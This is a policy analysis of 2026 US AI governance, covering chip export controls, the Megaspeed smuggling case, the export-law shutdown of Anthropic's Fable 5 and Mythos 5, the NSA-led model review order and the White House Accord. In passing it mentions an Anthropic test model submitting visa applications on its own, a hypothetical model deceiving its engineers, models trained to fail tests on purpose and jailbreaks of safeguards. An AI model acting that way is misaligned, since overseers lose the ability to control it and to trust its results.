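Megaspeed International, a Singapore company, rents computing power to Chinese companies from data centres in Southeast Asia. American investigators suspect it of diverting advanced Nvidia chips to China. According to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026), the Commerce Department began investigating in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the next month. American agents and the Singapore police inspected the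 company's sites, and the Justice Department then took over the criminal case. Singapore has confirmed that it looked into possible false declarations about servers sent on to Malaysia.

The case became a political scandal in November 2026, when Nvidia's co-founder Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive after scrutiny of his ties to Alice Huang, who used to run Megaspeed. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent accused the Commerce Department of restricting sales to Megaspeed too late. President Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China.

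At a closed House hearing on 1 December, Jensen Huang denied sharing confidential information with Alice Huang, according to CBS News' *Read Jensen Huang's opening statement from his closed-door congressional hearing* (2026). He also denied that Megaspeed had diverted chips to China, according to Stanciuc's *Jensen Huang tells Congress ‘national security must set the boundaries’* (2026). Two days later he told the Senate Banking Committee that people do smuggle computers with Nvidia chips into China.

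Chinese companies can also use chips without smuggling them, by renting them in countries such as Malaysia. The withdrawal of the Diffusion Framework had left such rentals largely unrestricted for eighteen months. On 16 November BIS filed a rule to restrict them, and it took effect three days later. Exporters now need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre that provides significant computing power to companies headquartered in China or another embargoed country. "Significant" means more than 12 million TPP (about 760 H200s), added up across linked data centres. Sales of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need licences, unless the buyer is headquartered in the United States.

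BIS (2026) described the rule in its press release as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Commerce presumably wanted to make clear that others had chosen the policy, but it is odd for the bureau with the expertise to announce that another department wrote its rule.

### What Congress wants to add

Congress is close to putting stricter controls into the annual defence bill, which it has passed every year for more than half a century. The Senate version has contained the AI OVERWATCH Act since July, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). Tim Scott, who chairs the Banking Committee, backed the chip measures on 3 December, as Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) noted. His was the last approval that the sponsors needed, according to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves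 to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, who describes three measures:

- The **AI OVERWATCH Act** would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, restrict remote access and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips.
- The **Chip Security Act** would make the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory checks for advanced chips sent abroad.
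- The **MATCH Act** would restrict chipmaking equipment from companies such as ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron in Japan, after giving their governments 150 days to adopt matching controls.

As of 5 December, none of this was law. BIS still presumes it will deny export licenses for Blackwell chips and reviews H200 sales case by case, although Nvidia has stopped making the H200. Bessent said in November that older chips needed no further restrictions, according to ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026).

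### What a six-month lead can pay for

Supporters of chip controls often argue that keeping China further behind gives American developers time to stop and test their models. In January 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, estimated that China was roughly six months behind at the frontier, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown*. A 30-day review before release would use about a sixth of that lead.

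This sum gives a sense of scale, but it probably overstates how much a review would set a developer back. Much of the 30 days can overlap with work the developer would do anyway, such as running its own tests or preparing servers. A late release also delays rivals that copy the developer's models. In January 2025, OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models. The table shows how much these two corrections could matter, taking six months as 180 days.

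| Assumption | Lead lost to a 30-day review | Share of the lead |
|---|---|---|
| No overlap and no copying | 30 days | 17% |
| 20 of the 30 days overlap with other work | 10 days | 6% |
| Half of the rival's progress comes from copying releases | 15 days | 8% |
| Both | 5 days | 3% |

Delays from reviewing several models in a row don't necessarily accumulate. If research continues during each review, every model comes out 30 days later than it otherwise would have, but the delay doesn't grow. Six reviews would use up the whole lead only if research stopped during each one.

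Other omissions make the calculation too optimistic. If a review finds a serious fault and the developer needs four months to fix it, the fix will take up two thirds of the developer's lead. A thief who steals the model's weights can wipe out the lead overnight. The lead may also be smaller than Hassabis thought. If it is three months, a 30-day review would use up a third of it.

Chip controls created only part of the American lead over China. If China would have been four months behind without them, they have added two months, enough time for two reviews of the full 30 days each. Nobody knows how much time they actually added. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips, not money, which suggests that the controls hurt. But DeepSeek trained the base model for its famous reasoning model on H800s, which Nvidia had designed to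 stay under the controls' first threshold. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, told Axios that no other country is close to the United States in building data centres or producing chips. American investment also explains much of that gap.

The argument also depends on someone using the time for safety, but no chip control requires American developers to use any of it for testing.

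### Knowing where the chips are

To work out who could train a frontier model, a regulator needs to know who has the chips. Chip controls are already producing that information, which may be their most valuable contribution to safety.

Location checks rely on the speed of light. A server at a known place sends the chip a coded challenge, and the chip returns an answer that only that chip could produce. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds or less, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. A smuggler can make the chip seem further away by delaying the answer, but can't make it seem closer. On 30 November Nvidia announced that smaller cloud companies outside the United States would have to install its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for government audits.

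The Chip Security Act may require less than its name suggests. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) examines the version that a House committee passed in March, which lets the Commerce Department choose among several methods, including location checks and inspections. The inspections need only be "periodic", so a dishonest operator might know when to hide its chips. The department would also have a year to introduce the requirement. Rehman admits to having no legal training, but is right that predictable inspections are easier to evade, which is why nuclear inspectors rely on short-notice visits.

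These measures apply only to chips that leave the country, although the leading American developers do much of their training at home. Biden's reporting scheme would have covered domestic clusters of about 100,000 H200s or more. The November rule covers Chinese customers abroad with about 760 or more, a threshold roughly 130 times lower. A cluster of 760 would need about ten years for a training run of 10^26 operations. The government therefore watches Chinese customers too small to train a frontier model, but does not generally require American companies to report clusters that could train one in weeks. Extending the tracking to American data centres would be technically easy because the chips are the same, but it would require a new legal basis and a government that wanted the information.

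### Chips in exchange for safety rules

Washington could also use access to chips as a bargaining tool. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Countries would first adopt their own rules for frontier AI, including risk assessments before large training runs. An international agency would check those rules, and only countries that passed could import the most advanced chips. Governments would make the agreement enforceable in stages, first by registering each chip under a unique number, then by tracing chips from owner to owner with random audits, and later by adding security features to the chips.

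The plan depends on chipmaking being very concentrated. Belfield notes that each of the sensitive goods in the nuclear trade has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips have between one and three companies. The incentive could also work domestically, since a government could refuse large numbers of chips to any developer that rejected oversight.

Some evidence suggests that this kind of leverage works. In 2024 the Emirati company G42 agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its systems, which opened the way to a $1.5 billion investment from Microsoft and better access to American technology. But Washington asked G42 to cut its ties with China, not to make its models safer. For sales of the H200 chip to China, it asked buyers for screening and American sellers for a share of the revenue.

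The United States would also have trouble demanding a certified safety regime from others without a binding federal rule of its own. And its leverage will shrink as China makes better chips. In 2025 Chinese regulators were already discouraging companies from buying the H20. Belfield expected such institutions to take years or even decades to build, and acknowledged that they would matter much less if developers found ways to train frontier models with fewer chips or to spread training over many sites.

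### Do chip controls crowd out safety laws?

The hearings on Megaspeed suggest that Congress is more united on chips than on AI safety. In *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026), Scott, a Republican, told anyone looking for bipartisanship that "you have found one". Elizabeth Warren, the committee's leading Democrat, wanted to "rein in unlimited development of artificial intelligence" but said she would fight for that in the coming Congress. She then turned to what everyone could agree on, "no matter your view of AI regulation generally".

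Chip controls are easier to vote for than a safety law. Most of their cost falls on Nvidia, equipment makers and foreigners, while American developers face weaker competition and may get more chips. A safety law would impose costs on all the leading developers at once. Nvidia still resisted chip controls hard. At the hearing, Senator Jim Banks said the company had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight his earlier bill, which Congress left out of last year's defence package.

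That does not show that the controls drew attention away from safety. The Banking Committee oversees export controls and would not have written a safety law instead. Many people want both chip controls and rules on AI developers, and groups such as Americans for Responsible Innovation campaign for both.

The timing also suggests that chip controls haven't replaced safety rules. If they had, we would expect governments to tighten one while relaxing the other. Instead, the Biden administration expanded both, and in 2025 the Trump administration cut back both, revoking the reporting order in January and abandoning the Diffusion Framework in May. In June 2026 it introduced voluntary model reviews, and in November it tightened the chip rules. These few decisions aren't conclusive, but they fit better with the view that both policies depend on how dangerous the people in charge think AI is.

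Chip controls may displace safety rules more in the executive branch than in Congress. BIS would have to handle the new licences, trace chips and investigate smugglers with a budget that was already too small for its existing work. The January rule alone was expected to add about 100 licence applications a year. If Congress also gave the bureau a safety rule to enforce, staff would probably put chips first because senators ask about them on television.

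### Rules for foreigners

The clearest limitation of chip controls is that they do not restrict domestic developers. An American company building a data centre in Ohio needs no export licence. The January rule also protected American customers' place in the queue for chips, which helps domestic developers train larger models sooner. A control meant to slow China can therefore speed up the development of frontier models.

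The law gives the government some power to use export controls on American developers, and in June 2026 the administration placed two of Anthropic's models under them. But these controls affect a developer only through its foreign customers and staff, so they don't apply when a company uses a model internally, with American employees on American soil. Such a model can still escape the company's control.

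Chip controls are a poor substitute for a safety rule. They are published and enforceable, but they are meant to limit foreign military power, and courts can hardly review them.

### Controls and cooperation with China

China's government objects strongly to the controls and can retaliate. When senators added the three measures to the defence bill in July, Beijing denounced them as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). In October 2025 it announced sweeping controls on rare earths, which manufacturers need for magnets and electronics, and suspended them only after Trump and Xi Jinping agreed a truce.

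Yet talks on AI have continued. In November 2024, two years after the chip controls began and weeks before another round, Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The channel for AI safety followed in September 2026. BIS issued its remote access rule the day Trump left for Asia, and Xi still called for cooperation at the meeting in Shenzhen. If Trump's guess about Lutnick is right, good relations with China also delayed a chip control.

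The controls may harm a serious agreement more than they harm talks. Two countries that agreed to limit their largest training runs would have to count each other's chips. As long as some of China's chips are there illegally, Chinese companies have good reason to hide them, because an honest inventory would give American prosecutors evidence. Negotiators would probably need to offer an amnesty for smuggled chips before inspections could begin.

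## How did Washington come to control model releases without a licensing law?

In June 2026 the Commerce Department used the law that keeps advanced chips out of China to take two American AI models offline, for Americans as well as foreigners. Two weeks later OpenAI limited the launch of its next model at the government's request. No federal statute requires developers to get permission before releasing a model, and President Trump had just signed an order disclaiming any such requirement. Critics call the result de facto licensing, meaning that developers need the government's consent in practice. Whether the label fits depends largely on what happens to a company that refuses.

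### A voluntary order

The administration changed course because of one model, Anthropic's Mythos. Anthropic announced it in April 2026 but judged it too risky to offer to the public because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The same month, Trump endorsed an AI "kill switch", according to the newsletter of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from technology. By early May the administration was reportedly planning to vet frontier models before release. Rozenshtein, Frazier and Ball (2026), in *Scaling Laws, Rapid Response*, discussed the plan as an "FDA for AI", after the agency that approves new medicines.

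The White House scaled back its executive order on AI before Trump signed it. A draft in May gave the government up to 90 days with a new model, and some industry officials wanted to cut that to 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). On 20 May the White House invited leaders of five AI companies to a signing ceremony the next afternoon, then called it off. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), in *AI Governance by Phone Call*, attribute the reversal to a few last-minute calls, even though the draft already disclaimed any mandatory authority. The version Trump signed on 2 June allowed 30 days.

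Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), has the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decide whether a model is a "covered frontier model". The NSA intercepts foreign communications and protects military networks, and its director bases the decision on a classified benchmark of the model's hacking ability. The developer then gives the government access to the model for up to 30 days. The developer and the government choose "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure, who get the model early and can use it to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems.

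Developers may decline all of this. Under Section 3(c), nothing in that part of the order authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Agencies had until 1 August to work out the details with the industry.

Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, an essay written within days of the signing, points out that the 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model. Press reports often wrongly described the period as a review before public release. The order doesn't define a trusted partner, limit how long the partners can have the model to themselves, or mention when everyone else gets it. A developer and the government could agree to restrict a model to those partners indefinitely.

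The order also set up a clearinghouse called Gold Eagle, where the Treasury, the security agencies and industry volunteers coordinate efforts to find software flaws and distribute patches. This is a sensible response to a model like Mythos, because defenders who suddenly learn of many flaws need to decide which to fix first. But the Congressional Research Service noted in July that the Treasury had not specifically requested money for the clearinghouse in the coming year's budget.

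The benchmark measures only hacking ability, so the order does not cover a model that could help someone make a pathogen, or one that its developer could not control, unless the model is also good at hacking. Even so, *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), by the law firm Ropes & Gray, warned that companies could come to feel they had to comply with the reviews and partner lists.

### Eighteen days offline

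By then, Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public with safeguards against its use for hacking. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and several private testers had spent thousands of hours attacking those safeguards before the launch. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* cites an official who told Axios that the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release.

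At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic had no quick way to identify which users were foreign nationals, so it switched both models off for everyone.

The letter did not explain the danger in detail. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) says that an American company had told senior officials that researchers could get around Fable's safeguards. Press reports identified the company as Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and builds its own models. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, would not confirm this to Congress. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he said, according to S&P Global, but on the government's evaluation of the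 risks. When lawmakers asked whether BIS had done the evaluation itself, Kessler pointed to CAISI, the department's testing centre.

Anthropic said there was little to evaluate. According to the company, the technique it had seen essentially asked Fable to read a piece of code and fix the flaws, and had found a few minor, known vulnerabilities that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find. Anthropic was not a neutral source, since it had just lost its best product, but the government had given it only verbal evidence, so outsiders had nothing to compare with its account.

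The official who spoke to Axios gave the broader reason that the model had to stay locked down, perhaps for a few weeks, until the government had strengthened its own defences. The dates fit this explanation. On 26 June a second letter let a list of trusted partners use Mythos 5, and the public got Fable 5 back on 30 June, two days before the June order's first deadlines for improving the defence of government networks.

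If that was the purpose, a short shutdown was a reasonable safety measure, and a licensing agency might have ordered the same thing. But the government had no milder measure ready. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, argues that the United States lacks both a standard way to evaluate a frontier model's security risks and proportionate remedies when it finds a problem. Commerce took two weeks to reach a compromise that let selected organisations use Mythos 5. An agency with a prepared procedure could have offered this on the first day.

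### How a rule about exports can shut down a model at home

BIS can tell a single company, confidentially and in writing, that it needs a licence for a particular kind of export. Lawyers call this an "is informed" letter. It worked on Anthropic in four steps:

1. Export rules treat the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. If an engineer in Ohio shows controlled designs to a Chinese colleague, the law counts this "deemed export" as sending them to China.
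2. Commerce treated use of an AI model as a release of the model. Someone who typed a question into Fable and got an answer had received an export.
3. The rules define foreign nationals broadly. The term covers people who are neither citizens nor lawful residents, along with companies incorporated abroad.
4. Anthropic therefore had to know both where its users were and what nationality they held. An internet address gives a rough location but not a passport, so a French tourist in Boston looks the same as an American in the next room.

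Wilful violations of export law can bring a prison sentence, so Anthropic could not rely on its best guess. Transformer argues that officials knew the company would have to shut the models down completely and chose export law for that reason. The letter's breadth supports this suspicion. One of the two provisions it cited concerns military intelligence in a handful of countries, including China and Russia, yet the letter covered foreigners from every country, including allies.

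The second step has the weakest legal basis. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, in the Harvard Law Review, explains that a user sees only a model's answers, not its weights, design or source code. BIS said in a 2016 rule that potential access to technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. The rules also exclude object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, from deemed exports, even though an engineer can, with effort, reconstruct the source code from it. Mayer Brown adds that BIS told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export. It also cites a bill in Congress that would give BIS power over remote access. The bill would be unnecessary if BIS already had that power.

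Commerce's best reply is that a model can leak through its answers. In "distillation", someone asks a model a huge number of questions and trains a new model on the replies, and Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. But according to the essay in the Harvard Law Review, the same reasoning would apply to object code, which the rules exempt. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), the law professor Alan Rozenshtein was more sympathetic to the government, calling the legal authority "plausible" but the facts murky. He also suggested that some individual answers might count as controlled technology, for instance if they contained information needed to build a controlled item. That theory could justify blocking those answers, but banning a whole model because of them is a stretch.

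The directive probably went beyond what the export rules allow, but this made little practical difference. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, and Fable was available again a week later. Courts seldom settle a new question of statutory power that fast. Officials could therefore use the same method again without having shown in court that it is legal, as long as they end each shutdown before a court rules.

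The method also gives the government less control over developers who publish their models' weights. Export rules exempt software that its owner has already distributed widely, and these developers have a much stronger claim to that exemption than those who rent out access. Nobody can recall weights once they are published. The government therefore has the most power over companies that keep their models on their own servers, which are also the ones best placed to fix a fault after release.

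### GPT-5.6 and the missing framework

OpenAI had planned to offer GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June. Instead it released the model to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI said it did so at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the change "bad news". On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes both events and makes the most detailed case against the arrangement.

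Those twelve days fell between release to trusted partners and release to the public, a period the June order had left open. The agencies had not yet written the framework meant to govern such cases. OpenAI described the limited launch as a short-term step while it helped the government develop a "repeatable process".

The agencies reportedly finished the framework in early August, but the administration declined to publish it. On 13 October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that it was still secret. Conner, who also wrote the Center for American Progress article, asks which models the framework covers, who may read it, and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters to Britain, whose testers usually see American models before release.

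There are good reasons to keep the NSA's test questions secret. A developer who knew them could train a model to fail them on purpose, and an enemy could learn from them which attacks the agency fears most. Neither reason applies to the framework's procedure, so the public could safely know who makes the decision, how long it may take and how a company can challenge it.

### The Accord and the Super Intelligence Force

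Over the summer, the worry shifted from people misusing AI to AI systems doing damage by themselves, particularly after the Hugging Face breach. The government's main response was the White House Accord, which six companies signed on 29 September. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the companies promised controls to track models' "capabilities and alignment" and stop them from hacking into systems. The Accord therefore deals with loss of control, which the June order left out.

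Trump praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing", and Vice President Vance said that day that the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

Trump also signed an order telling federal agencies to call AI "super intelligence". It gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition (Stanciuc 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*). The change is cosmetic for now. Existing laws and regulations stay as they are, as the law firm Wiley explains in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”*. If Congress later adopted the new definition, it might determine which systems a future law covers.

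On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to lead the government's work on AI (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The group adopted its charter on 15 October and has until 12 February 2027, 120 days later, to decide how the government should handle the technology (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The group commissioned a report on cybersecurity, biosecurity and "model control and accountability", but did not discuss any new laws or rules.

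The force's leaders had already warned all AI companies, after an Anthropic test model submitted visa applications, that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" or inadequate corrective action. No general federal law requires developers to report such incidents, but one of the force's vice chairs, defence undersecretary Emil Michael, is building a system to receive the reports.

### What the 31 December deadline requires

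The Accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies agreed to some at a meeting with the force. By 31 December, each company is to have an internal team that monitors model safety, an external auditor, and a public timetable for technical safety controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls should follow by 31 January 2027, and the companies also "aim" to hold a board committee meeting by then to review compliance. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports these dates and notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

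The deadline has no legal force. The White House published it in a post on X, no statute or regulation requires it, and the pledges remain voluntary. A company without an auditor on New Year's Day will have broken its pledge without breaking the law. Semafor, which broke the story, called the accord "nonbinding", as quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026).

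Other laws apply in limited cases. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive their customers, and securities law punishes those that mislead investors, so a company that falsely announced an audit could face serious legal trouble. But a company that hires a lenient auditor and openly names the firm has deceived nobody. The private-verification plan discussed earlier would at least have a public commission license the auditors.

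The deadline may still have some effect. Journalists and members of Congress can ask six companies on that date to name their auditors, and no company will want to be the only one without an answer. The companies also remember that in June the government took a company's best model off the market with a letter, which gives them a reason to keep a promise that no court would enforce.

### How the arrangement scores

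The arrangement has three main parts, and they fail the test for a binding safety rule in different ways.

| | Published and general | Aimed at severe harm | Enforceable | Open to court review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June order and August framework | Order published, framework secret | Hacking only | No, voluntary | Little to review |
| Directive of 12 June | No, a private letter to one company | Hacking only | Yes, with criminal penalties | Barely |
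| White House Accord | Published, but covers only six signatories | Yes, including loss of control | No, voluntary | Little to review |

This arrangement has real penalties only in the part that deals with misuse by hackers, and it addresses loss of control only through a promise. A company that discovered its newest model was deceiving its engineers would face no federal order unless the model was also good at hacking or officials found another law to use.

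Court review is weak even for the directive. The export-control statute bars most ordinary challenges, so Legion LegalTech had to argue that Commerce had exceeded its powers altogether, which is much harder to prove than that a decision was unreasonable. The June order expressly creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court.

Commerce could have made better use of its existing powers. Mayer Brown notes that BIS could publish a control in a holding category that its regulations provide for such purposes, with technical parameters identifying the models of concern. The control would apply to all developers, and each could check whether its model was covered before risking a violation. It would still concern only foreign access, and the doubts about remote use would remain.

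### Permission or cooperation?

The administration says it approves nothing and works with willing companies, and there is a fair case for this view. The June order explicitly denies any licensing power. In the first six months, the government is known to have blocked only one company's models, for less than three weeks, after a report of a specific fault. OpenAI could have ignored the request to limit GPT-5.6. It may have agreed partly out of self-interest, since it was pressing Washington for mandatory evaluations of advanced systems and had an interest in looking responsible.

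The order of events is a problem for this account. Officials asked Anthropic to hold back its models, Anthropic released them anyway, and the letter followed. OpenAI received a similar request two weeks later and complied. Two cases can't prove a policy, and the report of a jailbreak might have led to the letter even if nobody had asked for a pause. But to decide to comply, OpenAI's executives only had to think they might lose their model too if they refused.

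Anthropic's experience also suggests that cooperating with the government does not protect a developer. The government had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch, and the company still lost the model. AI developers got many of the burdens of a licence without the security that usually comes with one. In most licensing systems, a company that passes inspection can rely on the result for some time, as an aircraft maker does once it has a certificate.

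The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, accepts that the government may sometimes need to stop a model and that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. It objects to one person having unchecked power to decide. A president could name one party's national committee a trusted partner before an election but not the other's. He could delay one company's model while approving one from a competitor his family had invested in, or secretly demand changes to a model's political answers as a condition of release. There is no evidence that any of this has happened, but with a secret framework there might be none even if it had. The administration was also already fighting Anthropic over a Pentagon contract when it issued the directive.

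Dean Ball, who worked on the administration's AI Action Plan, objects that the requirements are secret and keep shifting. Events that summer support his objection. In early June the government asked for up to 30 days with a model before trusted partners received it. Ten days later it stopped a model that was already on sale, and by the end of the month it was asking OpenAI to delay a public launch for as long as officials needed. A developer planning a July release could not have learned from published documents what the government would want.

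### The Chokepoint State

Just Security's essay offers the broadest explanation of these events. It borrows the idea of a chokepoint from the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, who studied how powerful states cut others off from financial and information networks by controlling the hubs. In a "Chokepoint State", officials organise much of the government around such hubs and use them to reward allies, punish enemies and set rules. They rely on wide executive discretion and alliances with business leaders, and they avoid ordinary rulemaking and the courts where they can.

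Access to a frontier model makes a good chokepoint. A bank on the early-access list for a powerful hacking model can repair its systems before criminals have anything similar. The government also gains from access. Three days after the June order, Trump signed a memorandum telling the national security agencies to make the most advanced models broadly available to their own staff. The government therefore decides when the public gets a model and is also one of that model's most eager customers.

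The essay predicted that the leading developers would join in because they would benefit. They would help write the rules and could become the "trusted" names in the market, while smaller rivals would struggle to catch up. It notes that within a day of the signing, another law firm, A&O Shearman, was urging companies to position themselves for trusted-partner status.

The essay appeared before the directive of 12 June, and events have borne out only part of it. It predicted that courts would immediately stop any attempt at mandatory licensing that lacked a plausible basis in statute, but Commerce found a basis plausible enough to last 18 days. It also predicted that companies would sign up for the benefits, but fear now seems at least as important a motive. So far the government has not obviously used its control to favour allies. OpenAI had to wait twelve days even though it had signed a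 contract to supply the Pentagon's classified systems while Anthropic was at odds with the Pentagon. That delay is easier to explain if officials were mainly worried about hacking than if they were mainly rewarding allies.

### New economic policy, or an emergency?

The simplest explanation for Washington's move to control AI in 2026 is that a model became dangerous. The administration had promised not to license AI, but started looking for ways to control it within weeks of the Mythos announcement. Almost any government would have acted, whatever its views on free markets.

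Washington also restricted exports of American software for security reasons long before it returned to industrial policy. In the 1990s, when neoliberal ideas were at their height, the US government classed strong encryption as a munition. From 1993 to 1996, prosecutors investigated the programmer Phil Zimmermann because his encryption program had spread abroad. Officials relaxed most of the controls in 2000, after years of industry complaints and a series of lawsuits.

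The encryption controls appeared in published regulations and applied to every company, whereas the 2026 directive named one company's products. Under the encryption controls, software makers could still sell strong encryption to Americans, and several produced a weaker version for export. The 2026 directive left Americans without the products it named.

An emergency can explain a sudden private letter in June, but it poorly explains why the framework was still secret in October, or why the government responded to the later danger of uncontrolled AI systems with a promise from six companies. By then officials had had months to draft a public rule or ask Congress for one. They preferred to negotiate with chief executives, as they had over Intel's shares and Nvidia's sales to China. The NSA's leading role doesn't explain the Accord, though it probably explains some of the secrecy, since intelligence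 agencies habitually classify information.

The government acted because of the danger, and its preference for deals explains much of how it acted. Industrial policy does not by itself produce that preference. The Biden administration also practised industrial policy, but its reporting scheme set a published threshold for every developer. However, that administration never had to deal with a model like Mythos, and the scheme gave it no power to stop one.

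## Does treating AI as a security matter produce safety rules?

The Trump administration, which spent 2025 treating AI safety mainly as an excuse for regulation, changed course over Mythos. This suggests that officials who won't act on safety may act on security. Presenting an issue as a threat to national security justifies faster and less open procedures. The speed helps in an emergency, but when rules and decisions are secret, companies can't follow the rules and courts can't review the decisions.

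### How an issue becomes an emergency

Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde gave the standard account of this process, which they called securitisation, in their 1998 book *Security*. They argued that danger alone does not make something a security issue. People have to make it one, in three steps:

1. A speaker declares that something threatens the survival of a thing people value, such as the state, the economy or a way of life.
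2. An audience accepts the claim. Until it does, the speaker has only made an attempt.
3. The government takes exceptional measures, such as secrecy or emergency powers, that it could not have justified through ordinary politics.

People have presented AI as a security threat at least twice. In May 2023, hundreds of researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, but governments responded mostly with summits and, in the United States, Biden's reporting scheme. The June shutdown followed Anthropic's warning about Mythos in April 2026. That warning made a much smaller claim, but officials could test it, and it concerned networks they were responsible for.

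Critics complain that the theory does not clearly define the audience. This matters in the Mythos case because the audience was a small group of officials, and the government did not need Congress or the public to accept anything before it acted.

Buzan and his colleagues generally thought it better to keep issues in ordinary politics, because talk of survival shuts down debate. Safety rules belong to ordinary politics too. A security framing produces such rules only if lawmakers, after the emergency, turn the exceptional measures into published, general duties that courts can review. It fails to do so if the measures stay at officials' discretion, lapse when the alarm passes, or leave out dangers that do not interest security agencies.

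Congress has responded to a security threat with safety rules before. In the autumn of 2001 someone mailed anthrax spores to journalists and senators, and five people died. By June 2002 Congress had passed a law requiring laboratories that hold certain dangerous pathogens to register with the government, secure the pathogens and submit their staff to FBI checks. The regulations are public, carry fines and apply to every laboratory that holds a listed organism. But Congress passed the law after people had died, and a list of known organisms offers little protection against new ones.

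### What the framing has opened up

The best argument for the security framing is that it gets people to act when no other argument has persuaded them. It also gives safety testing access to expertise that civilian agencies lack. The NSA has tens of thousands of people at its headquarters, and *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) describes it as the only federal agency that can both attack-test the leading models and handle an encryption crisis. This understates the role of CAISI, which has tested frontier models for years, but CAISI is tiny by comparison.

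Some tests require classified knowledge. A company can't easily check whether its model gives away nuclear weapons secrets, because its staff aren't legally allowed to know them. From 2024, the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the American nuclear arsenal, tested Anthropic's models for this. The agency and Anthropic then built a filter that distinguished worrying nuclear questions from harmless ones with 96 percent accuracy in early trials.

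Cyberattacks and biological weapons are also among the more plausible ways a frontier model could cause mass harm, so a binding rule that covered only those two would be well worth having.

### Two institutes change their names

In 2025 Britain and the United States both removed the word "safety" from the names of their AI testing bodies, which provides a rough test of how much the framing matters.

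Britain made the change first, in February 2025, when it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would concentrate on risks such as weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child abuse images, and would not work on bias or free speech. It also set up a team on criminal misuse with the Home Office, the interior ministry. But the institute kept studying how people could lose control of AI systems. In April it published RepliBench, a set of tests of whether a model can copy itself to other computers, and in July it launched a £15 million fund for research on alignment, meaning how to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend.

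The American change in June went further. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained that people had used censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security", even though he was giving CAISI a security mission. It was to focus on "demonstrable" risks, such as hacking and biological and chemical weapons, and to assess foreign models. That September, CAISI reported that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get around its safeguards, compared with 8 percent for American models. The finding is useful, but it also served as an advertisement for American products.

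CAISI kept its testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. In 2025 it found two flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent that could have let an attacker take over a user's session, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day. So the technical work continued in both countries, but loss of control remained a much more visible part of it in Britain. The governments' instructions seem to have influenced this work more than the word "security" did.

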